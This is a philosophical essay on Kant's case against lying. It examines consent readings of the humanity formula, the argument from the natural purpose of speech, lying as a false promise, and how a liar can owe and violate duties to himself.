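
Hypothetical consent would excuse this borrower. Korsgaard rejects that result with the example of a thief who steals an object its owner was planning to give him. The owner may not mind, but the thief has still used him merely as a means. Fahmy (2022), in *Never Merely as a Means*, criticises the version of hypothetical consent that asks what a person could rationally agree to. If good reasons could replace a person's agreement, they might also justify forcing a life-saving treatment on a competent adult who refuses it.

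In *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, Kleingeld (2024) defends an account based on actual consent, which she first proposed in 2020. It requires anyone who uses another person to make that use conditional, as a matter of principle, on the other person's genuine agreement. Fahmy repeats Kleingeld's example of a dictator who selects members of an ethnic group for dangerous medical experiments. Even if one of them happens to agree, the dictator uses him merely as a means, because she would have experimented on him without his agreement.

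The false promise fails Kleingeld's test as well as the test of possible consent, because the borrower's plan rules out the lender's agreement to what the borrower is really doing.

### One loan, worked through

Korsgaard bases her reading on possible consent, as did the philosopher Onora O'Neill in *Between Consenting Adults* (1985). Korsgaard holds that people can agree to something only if they know what is going on and have some power to stop it. On this view, they can't agree to being forced, because they lack that power, or to being lied to, because they don't know what is going on.

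Suppose a borrower asks for 100 and promises to pay back 110 in a year, intending to pay nothing. If the lender believes him, she thinks she is lending him 100 for a year, but in fact he will keep it for good. She cannot agree to this, because she does not know about it. Her ignorance also leaves her no chance to choose whether to contribute to his end, so she cannot share it.

Korsgaard argues that a lender who sees through a false promise cannot agree to it, even by handing over the money. If the lender says "never mind the promise, just take the money", she is making a gift. If she hands it over without saying anything, she is only pretending to accept the promise. Korsgaard draws a general test from the example: a person cannot agree to an action that would become a different action once she understood it and could stop it.

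Korsgaard concludes that a liar treats the hearer's reason as a tool. A borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan works out which belief will make the lender hand over the money, and then gives her that belief. This account applies to any lie that works by deceiving someone, not only to false promises.

### Does the test condemn too much?

Fahmy discusses several cases in which people use others without their consent and seem to do nothing wrong. A passer-by gives CPR to an unconscious jogger. A police officer arrests a suspect. Someone looks out of the window to see whether the pedestrians are wearing coats, and dresses accordingly.

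Korsgaard's version of the test condemns only actions that depend on the other person's ignorance or powerlessness, so it does not rule out looking at the pedestrians' coats, which would work just as well if they knew about it. The rescuer did not make the jogger unconscious, and would presumably stop if the jogger woke up and objected. The arrest is a more serious problem, because officers could hardly enforce the law if suspects were free to refuse. Kant accepts that the state may use force in this way. But if force can be right even though the person cannot agree to it, the impossibility of agreement is not enough to prove that a lie is wrong.

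Kahn (2014), in *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks*, replies on O'Neill's behalf that some force may be needed to create conditions in which people can consent at all. A system of criminal justice, for example, protects people from those who would coerce them. But someone who lies to a murderer could defend the lie in a similar way, since a dead victim cannot consent to anything.

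Mahon (2024), in *Why deception is worse than coercion*, argues that deception is worse than coercion when the two do equal harm, and that permission to use force never entails permission to deceive. If Mahon is right, Kant can allow the arrest and forbid the lie. But Kant's reason can't be that the person deceived is unable to consent, because the person arrested is unable to consent too.

Fahmy proposes that one person uses another merely as a means only if the use violates a duty owed to the person used. The false promise qualifies because the borrower takes the lender's money without her valid consent. A lie is harder to classify when the liar takes nothing, because we must first know whether people have a duty not to lie to one another. Fahmy thinks that such prior duties can come from the other half of the humanity formula, the command to treat humanity always as an end. On her account,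 we cannot prove that a lie is wrong just by calling it a use of someone merely as a means.

Kahn later rejected consent readings altogether. In *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* (2022), he argues that they rest on a mistranslation of Kant's verb *einstimmen*, which he thinks is closer in meaning to "align" or "attune". He lists twenty passages containing the verb or related words, and in most of them "consent" would be a strained translation or make no sense.

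Kahn allows that "consent" could fit a passage where Kant says that a public law is not rightful if an entire people could not possibly agree to it. Like the passage about the lender, this one concerns what people could possibly agree to, so it may be a better guide to the lender passage than the others are. Even if Kahn is right about the verb, Kant also claims that the lender cannot contain the end of the action, and the lender's ignorance still explains that well.

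### Lies that benefit the hearer

A doctor tells a frightened patient that a dangerous operation is routine. The patient agrees, and the operation saves her life. Mahon quotes the philosopher Lars Svendsen, who holds that a lie like this takes away the patient's free and informed choice even if she later thinks the result "the best imaginable". The same follows from Korsgaard's account, since the patient never had the chance to decide whether to take the risk.

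Kant's argument is harder to apply when the liar asks nothing of the hearer. Suppose a visitor tells a dying man that his son is safe, although the son has been killed. Both of them want the dying man to have peace of mind. Kant claims that the lender can neither agree to how the borrower treats him nor share the borrower's end. The dying man also cannot agree to how he is treated, but he does share the visitor's end, if sharing an end only means wanting the same thing.

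The visitor may not be using the man at all. Kleingeld says the rescuer in the jogger example does not use the jogger, because the means of saving him is CPR. By the same reasoning, the visitor's means is the false statement, not the man.

Korsgaard can still condemn the lie, because she holds that any attempt to control people's reactions, except by appealing to their reason, treats them merely as means. But this is a much broader idea of use than the one in Kant's example, where the borrower gets money out of the lender.

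### Lies that nobody believes

A lie that fails to deceive may still be an attempt to use someone. Kahn distinguishes accounts of consent based on the agent's maxim from those based on the other person's condition. Korsgaard and O'Neill focus on the maxim. On their approach, a borrower whose lie fails is as much at fault as one whose lie succeeds, because his plan required the lender not to know what he was doing.

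This does not help with the student who lies to the dean, since his plan relies on the dean's policy about written confessions and not on the dean's ignorance. Even if the student takes advantage of this policy, he would do so equally by saying nothing. So if he wrongs the dean by using him, the lie does not add to that wrong.

### Agreeing in advance to hear lies

In *Kant and the perfect duty to others not to lie*, Mahon (2006) finds in the *Groundwork* a duty to others never to lie, but he argues that neither the universal law formula nor the humanity formula can establish it. He takes the universal law argument to be that liars apply a double standard, since they lie while expecting others not to. But people who lie only to those they believe are lying to them don't apply a double standard, so the argument doesn't rule out their lies. He thinks the humanity argument fails for lies told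 to people who have consented to being lied to without knowing which statements will be lies.

Suppose a volunteer in a psychology experiment signs a form saying that the researchers will tell her fifty things during the afternoon, one of them false. They then tell her, falsely, that the person in the next room is another volunteer. She reasonably believes them, since 98% of what they say is true. The lie deceives her, but she had agreed to be told one.

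Korsgaard considered this kind of objection in a footnote twenty years earlier. She accepts that a patient can ask her doctor not to tell her if she is fatally ill, even if she later asks. But a patient who does ask cannot be certain that the answer is true. Korsgaard also doubts that someone who had agreed to be lied to, without limiting the lies to a particular subject, would go on trusting the person they made the agreement with.

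This is a good reply in the doctor's case, because the patient knows which answer to distrust. It is much weaker in the volunteer's case, because she has little reason to doubt any particular statement.

One could also reply that the volunteer agreed to hear some lie, but not this one. However, a general agreement is often enough. A patient under anaesthetic cannot agree to each cut the surgeon makes, but her earlier agreement covers them.

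Honest bargaining is similar. Suppose the car seller has left the odometer alone and does not reveal that he would accept 2,500. He gets 3,000 only because the buyer does not know his lowest price. But she knows that sellers hide their lowest price, which seems to be why he does not use her merely as a means. If general knowledge of this kind is enough for the buyer, it is hard to see why it is not enough for the volunteer.

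A Kantian might instead say that nobody can validly consent to being lied to. Kant did think that consent sometimes makes no difference. As Kahn notes, he held that unmarried people who have sex use each other merely as means even if both agree.

Fahmy adapts a test from the legal theorist Victor Tadros for when consent makes no difference. If it would be wrong for a person to do something to herself for a certain purpose, it is also wrong for someone else to do it to her for that purpose, even if she consents. Fahmy applies the test to killing and to disrespect, but not to lying. Since Kant condemns lying to oneself, one could extend the test to lying and conclude that the volunteer's consent makes no difference.

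This reply might save the exceptionless duty, but it no longer relies on the argument about the lender. The lie would now be wrong because of what the volunteer owes herself, not because she cannot agree to it. She also probably isn't doing anything like lying to herself when she lets researchers mislead her about a stranger in the next room.

Finally, someone might reply that the researchers do not lie, because the volunteer's agreement removes the assumption that they are saying what they think. That may be true of a card game in which everyone expects bluffs. But the researchers need the volunteer to take their statements as sincere, and she does.

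Mahon's objection therefore succeeds against the argument from possible consent, but it establishes only a narrow exception. It does not cover the lender or the murderer at the door, because neither has agreed to hear lies.

### Lying, laying a false trail and misleading with the truth

Korsgaard accepts that her argument counts against much more than lying. Someone who embellishes a story or stresses a detail to be sure of getting a certain reaction is also trying to control the listener.

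Pruss considers this breadth a fault in Kant's theory. He returns to the woman who leaves false footprints to escape a murderer. The murderer cannot knowingly agree to follow a false trail, and she uses him, in Pruss's word, as an "automaton" for her own purposes. She therefore violates the humanity formula for the same reason a liar does, although most people think she does nothing wrong.

Pruss thinks that Kant focused on the wrong feature of lying. A speaker vouches for what she asserts, whereas a murderer misled by a false trail of footprints has trusted only the generalisation that where there are footprints, people have usually walked, so he has no right to feel betrayed. In Pruss's view, laying the false trail and lying are both open to the objection that they aim at a false belief, but lying is also a betrayal. He considers it worse than breaking a promise made in good faith, because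 the promise-breaker is no longer asking for trust when she breaks her word.

Pruss uses this distinction to answer people who say that a strict ban on lying values truth above life. Someone who would lay a false trail to escape a murderer, but would not lie to him, is willing to deprive him of the truth. She refuses, however, to ask for his trust and betray it.

Kahn explains that O'Neill permits some deception in another way, by applying the humanity formula only to a person's fundamental maxim and not to every intentional detail of an action. Planning a surprise party for a friend may then be permissible, since the secrecy is incidental to an act of friendship. The woman who leaves a false trail of footprints may also act permissibly, if her fundamental maxim is to save her life. But Kahn points out that the same reasoning could permit a lie to a Nazi, so O'Neill's approach can't excuse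 the false trail and still ban every lie.

True statements that mislead are harder for Pruss to classify. Suppose the car buyer asks whether the car has ever been in an accident. The seller knows that the previous owner crashed it, but he answers truthfully, "I've driven it for two years without a scratch." The buyer cannot agree to this any more than to a false answer, so on Korsgaard's account the seller uses her merely as a means.

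On Pruss's account, the seller has vouched only for his own two years of driving. But he has also invited the buyer to trust him to answer her question, whereas the woman who left the footprints never invited the murderer to trust her. So betrayal of trust distinguishes lying from laying a false trail more clearly than it distinguishes lying from misleading someone with the truth.

### Was manipulation Kant's objection to lying?

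Bacin denies that Kant thought lying was wrong because it manipulates the hearer. If that were the reason, lying would be only one example of a more general wrong, interfering with other people's choices, whereas Kant treats lying as wrong in itself. Lying would also wrong only other people, which fits neither the Doctrine of Virtue nor the reply to Constant. Bacin concludes that lying and misleading are different kinds of wrong, even when both are meant to deceive, because only lying damages the speaker's own moral standing.

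One part of Bacin's argument is weak because Korsgaard's argument does not require harm. Bacin treats manipulation as a harm to the hearer, and then points out that Kant thinks lying is wrong whether or not it does harm. On Korsgaard's argument, a borrower who lies to a lender uses her even if she would gladly have given the money away and so may lose nothing she wanted to keep.

Bacin's claim that Kant never explains lying in this way is also hard to reconcile with 4:429, where Kant says that the man who makes a lying promise uses another person merely as a means. The claim is more convincing about what Kant wrote in 1797. Mahon likewise argues in *Kant and the Ethical Duty Not to Lie* that the *Groundwork* appears to include an ethical duty to others not to lie, while the later works include such a duty only to oneself.

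A duty to oneself could also forbid the lie to the volunteer, since her permission does not change what the researchers do to themselves by lying.

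## Does lying misuse the natural purpose of speech?

In the Doctrine of Virtue, Kant argues that a liar uses the human capacity to communicate thoughts for an end directly opposed to its natural purpose (6:429). This argument does not depend on how many people lie or on what the hearer could agree to. If it is right, lying to the volunteer who had agreed to hear one false statement is also wrong, because her agreement does not change the purpose of speech.

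### The argument in steps

1. The capacity to communicate thoughts has a natural purpose, which is to let other people know what the speaker thinks.
2. A liar uses words that intentionally contain the contrary of what he thinks.
3. He therefore uses the capacity for an end directly opposed to its purpose.
4. It is wrong to use this capacity for an end directly opposed to its purpose.
5. Every lie is therefore wrong.

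Kant states the first three steps but not the fourth. He moves directly from the third to the claim that the liar renounces his personality, meaning roughly his standing as a moral being. The argument needs step 4 because a capacity's purpose does not by itself determine what anyone should do.

None of the steps requires that the lie harm or deceive anyone. So the student who denies cheating to a dean who already knows the truth misuses speech as much as the borrower does.

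### From Augustine to Wolff

The argument is much older than Kant. Augustine, in *The Enchiridion*, a handbook of Christian belief from the early fifth century, wrote that people have speech to make their thoughts known to one another, and that using it to deceive is therefore a sin. He thought a lie was still a sin when it helped someone, just as a theft is still a sin when the thief takes from a rich man who never feels the loss and gives to a poor man. Augustine thought that people who lie only to save others from injury have reached a high standard of goodness. He praised their intention, but thought their deceit deserved pardon at most.

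In the thirteenth century, Aquinas argued in the question *Lying* of his *Summa Theologiae* that words are naturally signs of what a person thinks, so it is unnatural to signify something that one does not think. He concluded that lying is a bad kind of act and that no good end can make it permissible. He considered the objection that, since a surgeon may cut off a limb to save the body, a person may cause a false belief to prevent a killing. He answered that a lie is disordered in itself, apart from any damage it does, and that nobody may use a disordered act to prevent harm. He allowed, however, that a person may prudently hide the truth.

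Aquinas held that lying is disordered because the speaker's words don't match their thoughts, so he counted even a joking falsehood as a lie. Proops and Sorensen observe in *De-stigmatizing the Exegetical Attribution of Lies* that, by this standard, Kant encouraged lying when he advised dinner guests to follow serious conversation with jokes.

The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf also started from the purpose of speech, but he reached a far more permissive conclusion. In *On the Duty of the Users of Language*, a chapter of his 1673 textbook, he calls language an instrument of human society. Its users have tacitly agreed to give words their usual meanings, because otherwise nobody could learn another person's thoughts from his speech. But this agreement does not oblige anyone to reveal his thoughts. That obligation must come from something else, such as a contract, a duty to help someone, or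 business that the parties cannot complete without disclosure.

Pufendorf therefore counts an untruth as a lie only if the hearer has a right to know what the speaker thinks. He allows untruths told to protect an innocent man, comfort the grieving, persuade a reluctant patient to take medicine, or mislead an enemy. He adds that people invented language "not only for others, but also for our own sake", so a speaker may use it to his own advantage if he violates nobody's right.

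Bacin also finds the argument from the purpose of speech in Christian Wolff, the leading German philosopher of the generation before Kant. Wolff already distinguished truth, which concerns the content of what someone says, from truthfulness, which is a virtue.

### What Kant changed

Kant drops Pufendorf's condition that the hearer must have a right to know, and with it the long list of permitted untruths. He also argues that a liar wrongs himself by misusing his own capacity for speech, even if he profits from the lie. According to Bacin, earlier moralists thought a liar violates a duty to himself only because he may damage his own interests or reputation. Baumgarten even thought a person could have a duty to himself to tell a necessary lie if it would save his life. Kant dismisses damage to the liar as a mere error in prudence.

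Kant's version also does not assume that God gave people speech. In a nearby passage on sexual love (6:424), he explains that when people call something a natural end, they think of its cause by analogy with an intelligent one, as if it had acted on purpose, without claiming that it has understanding.

Despite these changes, Alasdair MacIntyre (1994), in *Truthfulness, Lies, and Moral Philosophers*, places Kant late in the tradition of Augustine and Aquinas, which bans every lie because of what lying is and not because of its effects. He says this tradition treats a lie as an offence against truth. Bacin objects that Kant does not treat truth as an independent value that people must always respect. The householder's accidentally true statement supports Bacin, because Kant calls it a lie even though it deprives the murderer of no truth.

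### Objections to the argument

Pufendorf's remark that language also serves the speaker suggests one objection, that speech has many purposes. People use it to comfort, tease and bargain, and to keep others from learning things. If protecting the speaker and his friends is among the natural purposes of speech, the householder who lies to the murderer is using speech for one of them.

Kant can reply that he is discussing the capacity to communicate thoughts, not speech in general. A singer is not using this capacity, but a liar has to, because he presents his words as his thoughts. This reply protects step 1, but step 1 now says little more than that a capacity to communicate thoughts is for communicating thoughts, so the argument depends on step 4.

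Step 4 is hard to defend, since people often use their capacities against their natural purposes without doing anything wrong. A wine taster, for example, takes wine into her mouth and spits it out. The human face is a closer parallel to speech because it naturally shows what a person feels. A grieving host who smiles at his guests uses his face against this purpose, and few people would blame him.

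Kant's own discussion of sex raises the same doubt. Zanchet points out in *Towards a Holistic View of Self-Deception in Kant's Moral Psychology* that Kant treats the preservation of the species as the natural end of sexual love, much as he treats communication as the natural end of speech. Someone who denies that sex is wrong whenever it cannot lead to children has no reason to accept the same inference about speech. Kant himself seems to have doubted this inference. At 6:425 he admits that it is not easy to prove that an unnatural use of one's sexual capacity violates a duty to oneself. He bases the proof on the claim that such a person gives up his personality by using himself merely as a means, so even here he did not think that conflict with a natural purpose was enough to show a violation.

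Bacin lists six commentators who find the argument about speech weak, mainly because an appeal to natural purposes seems out of place in Kant's ethics. Kant wanted to base morality on reason alone, and he denied that the rule against lying applies only to human beings. A rule based on how nature has equipped human beings could not bind other rational beings.

Kant does appeal to natural purposes elsewhere. In the *Groundwork* (4:395) he assumes that a living thing has no organ for any end unless that organ is the most suitable one for it. But using this assumption to understand living things is different from deriving duties from it. Zanchet draws on Paul Guyer, who argues that the natural purposes in Kant's discussions of suicide and sex may help someone notice or illustrate a duty but do not prove that it exists. If the same is true of speech, step 4 still needs a proof.

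### Was this Kant's main proof?

Bacin thinks Kant restates the traditional argument to show something its earlier defenders overlooked, that a liar misuses a capacity of his own and so wrongs himself. On this reading, Kant's case does not rest on the purpose of speech, and language has no higher value than other natural capacities. It matters only because it is the instrument people use to be insincere.

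Bacin also argues that the traditional argument could not prove the kind of duty Kant's section is about. Misusing a natural capacity could at most violate a person's duty to himself as a living being that happens to have reason, while Kant is discussing a duty that people have to themselves merely as moral beings. Bacin therefore looks for the real proof in Kant's idea of an inner lie, in which a person is insincere before his own conscience.

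This interpretation makes Kant's ethics more consistent, but the word "thus" at 6:429 counts against it. Kant writes that a lie is opposed to the natural purpose of the speaker's capacity to communicate thoughts and is *thus* a renunciation of personality, which makes the purpose of speech look like a premise, not just a traditional way of introducing the subject. Bacin has shown that Kant had good reason not to rely on the argument from natural purpose, but has not shown that Kant avoided relying on it.

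### A rule built into assertion

MacIntyre describes a version of the argument that does not mention nature's purposes in giving people speech. Children learn two rules about lying. Adults teach them one explicitly, usually after catching them in a lie, and it often allows exceptions. Children have already learned the other by learning to talk, because to assert something is to present it as true. MacIntyre words this second rule as "Assert p, only if p is true", and it has no exceptions for kind or protective lies. Liars depend on it too, since they succeed only if other people assume they are following it.

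As it stands, the rule forbids too much for Kant's purposes. A passer-by who gives a stranger wrong directions by mistake breaks it, even though he is being truthful. Kant would need a rule against asserting what one does not believe.

It is also unclear why breaking a rule of language should be morally wrong. Someone who calls a spoon a fork misuses English but wrongs nobody. MacIntyre answers that a liar relies on other people's regard for truth without sharing it, and that this offends against everyone's rationality, including the liar's own. The first part of this answer resembles the complaint about the borrower who depends on other borrowers' honesty. If lying is wrong for that reason, the rule of assertion adds little to the universal law argument.

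### Speaking as promising

In a draft for *The Metaphysics of Morals* (23:267), which Bacin quotes in a footnote, Kant suggests another reason why insincere speech is wrong. He defines speaking as the capacity to communicate one's thoughts, joined with the will that what one communicates fully match what one thinks. On this definition, anyone who speaks also makes a "promise of this agreement". Kant adds that without sincerity, speech would be useful but nobody could use it.

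Taken literally, the definition makes lying impossible, because a liar does not will that his words match his thoughts and so would not be speaking at all. Kant must mean that a speaker presents himself as having this will, just as the borrower presents himself as intending to repay. A liar then gives his word that he is saying what he thinks, while knowing that he is not. His assurance concerns the present, so it is more like a jeweller's guarantee that a ring is gold than an ordinary promise, but it is false in the same way as the borrower's promise.

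If every lie contains a false promise, the *Groundwork*'s arguments about the borrower might apply to all lies, not only to lying promises.

Hazlett defends a similar view in *Truthfulness without Truth*. He holds that lying is a kind of false promising, and he builds on Austin's remark that a person who says "I know" gives others his word. He argues mainly against the theory that lying is bad because false beliefs are bad. He imagines Karen, a nervous tennis player who will play embarrassingly badly unless she believes, falsely, that she and her opponent are evenly matched. A friend tells her that they are. The false belief is good for Karen, yet the friend would still prefer to have given her confidence without lying. Hazlett concludes that something is bad about the lie besides the belief it causes, and his explanation is that the lie is a false promise.

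The promise version avoids the main objections to the natural version. It allows speech to have any number of purposes, because a speaker makes the promise only when he offers a statement as his own thought. It replaces the doubtful step 4 with the more plausible claim that false promises are wrong. And because a promise is an act of will, any rational being that could speak insincerely could make one, whatever its natural purpose.

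Pufendorf could object that speakers have agreed only on what words mean, not on revealing their minds. Kant's note contains the answer that a person may stay silent, but takes on the obligation to reveal his mind if he chooses to make a statement. He can't escape that obligation by secretly intending to promise nothing. Pufendorf himself says that people must take one another to mean what their words indicate, because signs would be useless if a hidden thought could cancel them.

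A more serious worry is circularity. At 6:429 Kant treats honesty in promises as one form of truthfulness in declarations. If a false promise is wrong because it is a lie, he can't also say that a lie is wrong because it is a false promise. He can avoid the circle by relying on the *Groundwork*'s separate arguments against false promises, but those have their own weaknesses, including the case of the emigrant who borrows just before leaving the country.

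### Which lies break a promise?

The promise version covers fewer lies than the argument it replaces, because a promise, unlike a natural purpose, depends on the people who make and receive it. Someone who receives a promise can usually release the other person from it. The volunteer seems to have released the researchers for one statement out of fifty, so they may break no promise when they lie to her.

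The student's lie to the dean is also hard to include. Kant assumed in his lectures that a promise both parties know to be false is not a real promise. If that is right, the student has promised the dean nothing.

Hazlett accepts a similar result and denies that such bald-faced lies are lies. He compares them to hitting a politician with a foam bat, which insults the victim but doesn't injure them as a real bat would. This keeps his theory consistent, but Kant could not take the same view without giving up his definition of lying at 6:429, under which the student does lie.

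The argument also fails to cover forced statements. Hazlett imagines a highwayman who holds a sword to a traveller's throat until the traveller says he will pay £500 when they reach Edinburgh. In Hazlett's view, the traveller has promised nothing, and a person forced in the same way to state a falsehood has asserted nothing and so has not lied. Hazlett suggests that the answer to the murderer at the door may be similar. The comparison is strongest in the case Kant accepts from Constant, where the householder cannot avoid answering yes or no.

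The householder might also argue that a promise to help a murderer is not binding. Aquinas allows that a person who has promised something clearly illicit does well to change his mind. But this excuses breaking a promise, not making one insincerely. The householder never intends to tell the murderer what he thinks, so if he is free enough to make a promise at all, he makes a false one.

Even then, the lie is forbidden only if every false promise is forbidden. Hazlett thinks false promises are always somewhat bad, but saving a life can outweigh this, so he permits the lie to the murderer. To derive an exceptionless ban on lying from the draft note, Kant would have to show that nothing can justify a false promise, even one made to a murderer.

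## How can a liar wrong himself?

In the Doctrine of Virtue, Kant calls lying the greatest violation of people's duty to themselves purely as moral beings (6:429). If he is right, nobody else's permission can excuse a lie, because the liar owes this duty to himself. The argument would then cover the researchers' lie to the volunteer and the student's lie to the dean. It assumes that people can owe duties to themselves and that every lie degrades the liar, and many philosophers reject these claims.

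### From a false appearance to lost dignity

Kant does not number his steps, but the section on lying (6:429–430) contains this argument:

1. Whether a lie harms anyone has nothing to do with what makes lying a vice.
2. A liar says something that he does not believe, and so puts a false appearance in place of the person he is.
3. By doing this he throws away his dignity as a human being.
4. Each person has a duty to himself not to throw away his dignity.
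5. Every lie therefore violates a duty to oneself, even if the liar means well.

Kant reaches step 1 by elimination. If lying were a vice because it harms other people, it would violate only a duty to them. If it were a vice because it harms the liar, it would be merely imprudent. Kant concludes that the vice must consist in what the liar does to himself simply by lying. But he leaves out the possibility that a lie wrongs the person lied to without harming her. He had argued in the *Groundwork* that the borrower wrongs the lender by using her merely as a means, and that argument did not depend on harm. So the elimination shows at most that harm is not what makes lying wrong, and it leaves open whether the liar is the person wronged.

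In step 2, Kant says that the liar becomes "a mere deceptive appearance of a human being". Bacin takes this to mean that the liar presents himself as someone acting on a better maxim than his own. The borrower presents himself as a man who intends to repay, and the student as someone who did his own work. The student does this even though the dean is not fooled, so step 2 covers lies that deceive nobody.

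Kant adds that a liar has even less worth than a thing, because a thing is at least something real that people can use. He seems to mean that a broken clock is still usable brass, whereas the honest borrower the liar pretends to be does not exist. Allen Wood thinks Kant exaggerates, and the remark is certainly not necessary for the argument.

Step 3 depends on what Kant means by dignity, which he contrasts with price a few pages later (6:434–435). Anything with a price can be exchanged for something of equal value. Considered as animals, human beings have a low price, since even their intelligence only makes them more useful than other animals. But as persons capable of morality they have dignity, a worth for which there is no equivalent. Someone who gave up his dignity for something else would therefore make a bad exchange, whatever he got.

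Yet Kant also denies that anyone can lose this worth. He calls it inalienable (6:436), and in discussing suicide he says that a person cannot renounce his personality as long as he has duties, that is, as long as he lives (6:422). When he writes that the liar throws away his dignity and "as it were" annihilates it, he presumably means that the liar acts as if he had none. This claim is weaker than the wording of step 3 suggests, and the difference matters when the lie is a noble one.

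### One person under two aspects

To explain how someone can have duties to himself, Kant considers a human being in two ways (6:418). As a natural being, or *homo phaenomenon*, he is an animal with reason, who can work out how to get what he wants and act accordingly. As a moral being, or *homo noumenon*, he has inner freedom, meaning that he can act on principles of reason even against his inclinations. He can have obligations, including obligations to the humanity in his own person, only when considered as a moral being.

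Suppose a traveller has an expensive watch to declare at customs. As a natural being, he wants to avoid the tax and estimates how likely the officers are to search his bag. As a moral being, he can ask whether he may lie about the watch at all, and he can tell the truth even if he is certain that nobody will search him.

Kant divides duties to oneself into those people have as animals that are also moral beings and those they have merely as moral beings. He refuses to divide them into duties to the body and duties to the soul, because neither experience nor reason proves that the soul is a separate substance (6:419). Suicide, drunkenness and gluttony violate the duties people have to themselves as animals, by damaging the body or clouding the mind. A liar may be healthy and needs a clear head, so if he wrongs himself, he must do so in another way.

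### The speaking machine

Kant describes that other way at 6:430. As a moral being, a person may not use himself as a natural being merely as a means, as though he were a "speaking machine" with no connection to the inner end of communicating his thoughts. He may speak only if his words agree with what he declares as a moral being.

If a railway station loudspeaker announces that a late train is on time, nobody would call the loudspeaker insincere, because it has no thoughts for its words to match. A liar does have thoughts, but he uses his voice as if he had none, choosing whatever words will produce the result he wants.

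The phrase "merely as a means" recalls the argument about the lender, but the explanation must be different. The lender could not agree to how the borrower treated her because she did not know what he was doing, whereas the liar knows what he is doing to himself and agrees to it. Kant must therefore hold that some uses of oneself are wrong even with one's full agreement. He says something similar about suicide at 6:423, where he describes the natural being as entrusted with preserving the humanity in his own person. Being entrusted with it means that he may not dispose of it, even willingly.

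Kant also needs to say more than that a liar's words don't match his thoughts. A court interpreter says "I never saw the gun" for a witness she doesn't believe. In a way she acts as a speaking machine, but she does nothing wrong, because everyone in court knows that the statement is the witness's. A liar, by contrast, offers the words as his own. As Bacin argues, what matters is the liar's decision to break the condition that his declarations agree with his thoughts.

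This doesn't explain why breaking the condition should degrade the speaker rather than only mislead the hearer. The best clue Kant gives is which other vices he groups with lying.

### Why Kant groups lying with avarice and servility

The chapter covers three vices: lying, avarice and servility. Kant uses "avarice" for the miser's habit of hoarding money while leaving his own needs unmet, and "servility" for belittling one's own moral worth to win someone's favour. He says that people with these vices make it their "basic principle to have no basic principle", and hence no character (6:420). They give up the privilege of acting on principles and become playthings of their inclinations.

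Earlier moralists had not grouped the vices this way. According to Bacin, they had treated flattery as a wrong to other people and humility towards others as a duty to oneself. Kant connects the two by arguing that a flatterer degrades himself, since he measures his worth by another person's opinion when the only proper measure is the moral law. Bacin compares all three vices to "moral suicide".

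Edwards's *Imperfect Duties Alone Are Duties of Virtue?* examines a passage in which Kant speaks of "moral self-preservation" (6:419). Kant there distinguishes positive duties, which require people to improve themselves, from negative duties, which forbid them to act against the end of their nature. This distinction helps explain why he calls the duty not to lie a perfect duty, since a person can comply with it simply by not lying.

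The miser, the flatterer and the liar each become subordinate to something they ought to control or judge for themselves. Money is useful only for what it buys, but the miser submits to it, which Kant calls slavish (6:434). The flatterer lets others judge his worth for him, and the liar lets his desires determine what he claims to think.

The comparison is most convincing when a single act shows two of the vices. A courtier who tells a minister that his dull speech was brilliant is both lying and grovelling. In a similar example from Kant (6:431), a servant follows his master's orders and tells a caller that the master is not at home. The lie allows the master to slip out and commit a crime that the guard sent to arrest him would have prevented. Kant holds the servant partly to blame, despite his orders, because he violated a duty to himself by lying.

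But the claim that such people have no principles is odd, since a miser may strictly follow a principle of never spending a penny he can save, and a spy may lie by a demanding code. Kant must mean that they have no principle that holds regardless of what they want. This is plausible for the miser, whose rule is only as strong as his love of money, but less so for someone who lies to protect another person and would much prefer not to.

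### How could anyone owe himself a duty?

A creditor can forgive a debt. A person who owes a duty to himself is both creditor and debtor, so it seems he could release himself whenever he liked. A duty he could escape at will would not bind him. Kant states this paradox at 6:417, and says that a duty to oneself would be a contradiction if "I" meant the same thing in both roles. In discussing suicide, he also mentions the legal maxim that nobody wrongs a willing person (6:422). This too suggests that a liar cannot wrong himself, since he lies willingly.

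Kant first argues that people must have duties to themselves, because otherwise they would have no duties at all, even to others. A person can recognise an obligation to someone else only by putting themselves under it, because the law that binds them always comes from their own reason (6:417–418). He then resolves the contradiction by distinguishing two aspects of the same person. The person as a free moral being imposes the obligation, and the person as a natural being must obey it.

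The American philosopher Marcus Singer called Kant's claim that all duties depend on duties to oneself a "blatant non-sequitur". *Kantian Duties to the Self, Explained and Defended* (Timmermann, 2006) tries to defend the claim but rejects several easy interpretations of it. Kant can't mean that every duty of mine is a duty to me just because it is mine, since that would be like arguing that every action is selfish because somebody does it for himself. He can't mean that people must deal with duties to themselves first, since nobody has to refrain from suicide before refraining from theft. He also can't mean only that people need self-discipline to help others, because self-discipline would then matter only as a means.

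On Timmermann's own interpretation, nobody else can bind me directly, because Kant thinks moral laws must come from a person's own reason. Other people's claims bind me only if I recognise them through my own reason. Kant also seems to assume that people owe a duty to whoever makes the law, so a borrower owes repayment both to the lender and to his own reason.

This explains what Kant wrote, but it doesn't distinguish lying from other wrongs, because repaying a loan and refraining from theft are also duties to oneself in Timmermann's sense. Kant's section on lying requires a narrower kind of duty, one that a person violates by how he treats himself, and Kant still has to prove that lying violates such a duty.

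Distinguishing two aspects of a person helps with the worry that he could waive a duty to himself. If the moral being is his reason, it cannot release him on a whim, just as a judge may not acquit a defendant out of generosity. Critics have replied that a duty between two parts of a person isn't a duty to oneself, since the whole person then owes himself nothing. Kant can answer that aspects are not parts. But if the same whole person appears in both roles, the distinction alone does not stop him from releasing himself. He cannot do so because reason gives him no authority to, and this could be true of a duty whether he owes it to himself or to someone else.

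### Singer's objection and its critics

Singer gave the paradox its standard modern form in an article of 1959. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, quotes its three premises, which amount to this:

1. If one person has a duty to another, the other has a right against him.
2. Anyone who has a right against someone can give it up and release him from the obligation.
3. Nobody can release himself from an obligation.

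Premises 1 and 2 imply that a man with a duty to himself could release himself from it, but premise 3 rules this out. Singer concluded that there are no duties to oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* explains that he thought talk of them is metaphorical. A woman who says "I owe it to myself to take a holiday" means that she has every right to take one and would be foolish not to.

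Kant's defenders usually deny that whoever is owed a duty can always waive it. Timmermann argues that Singer begs the question, because nobody who believes in duties to oneself would grant that people can release themselves at will. He adds that the power to release someone has limits even between two people. A woman can excuse a friend from a lunch appointment, but she can't make it right for him to enslave her by saying she doesn't mind.

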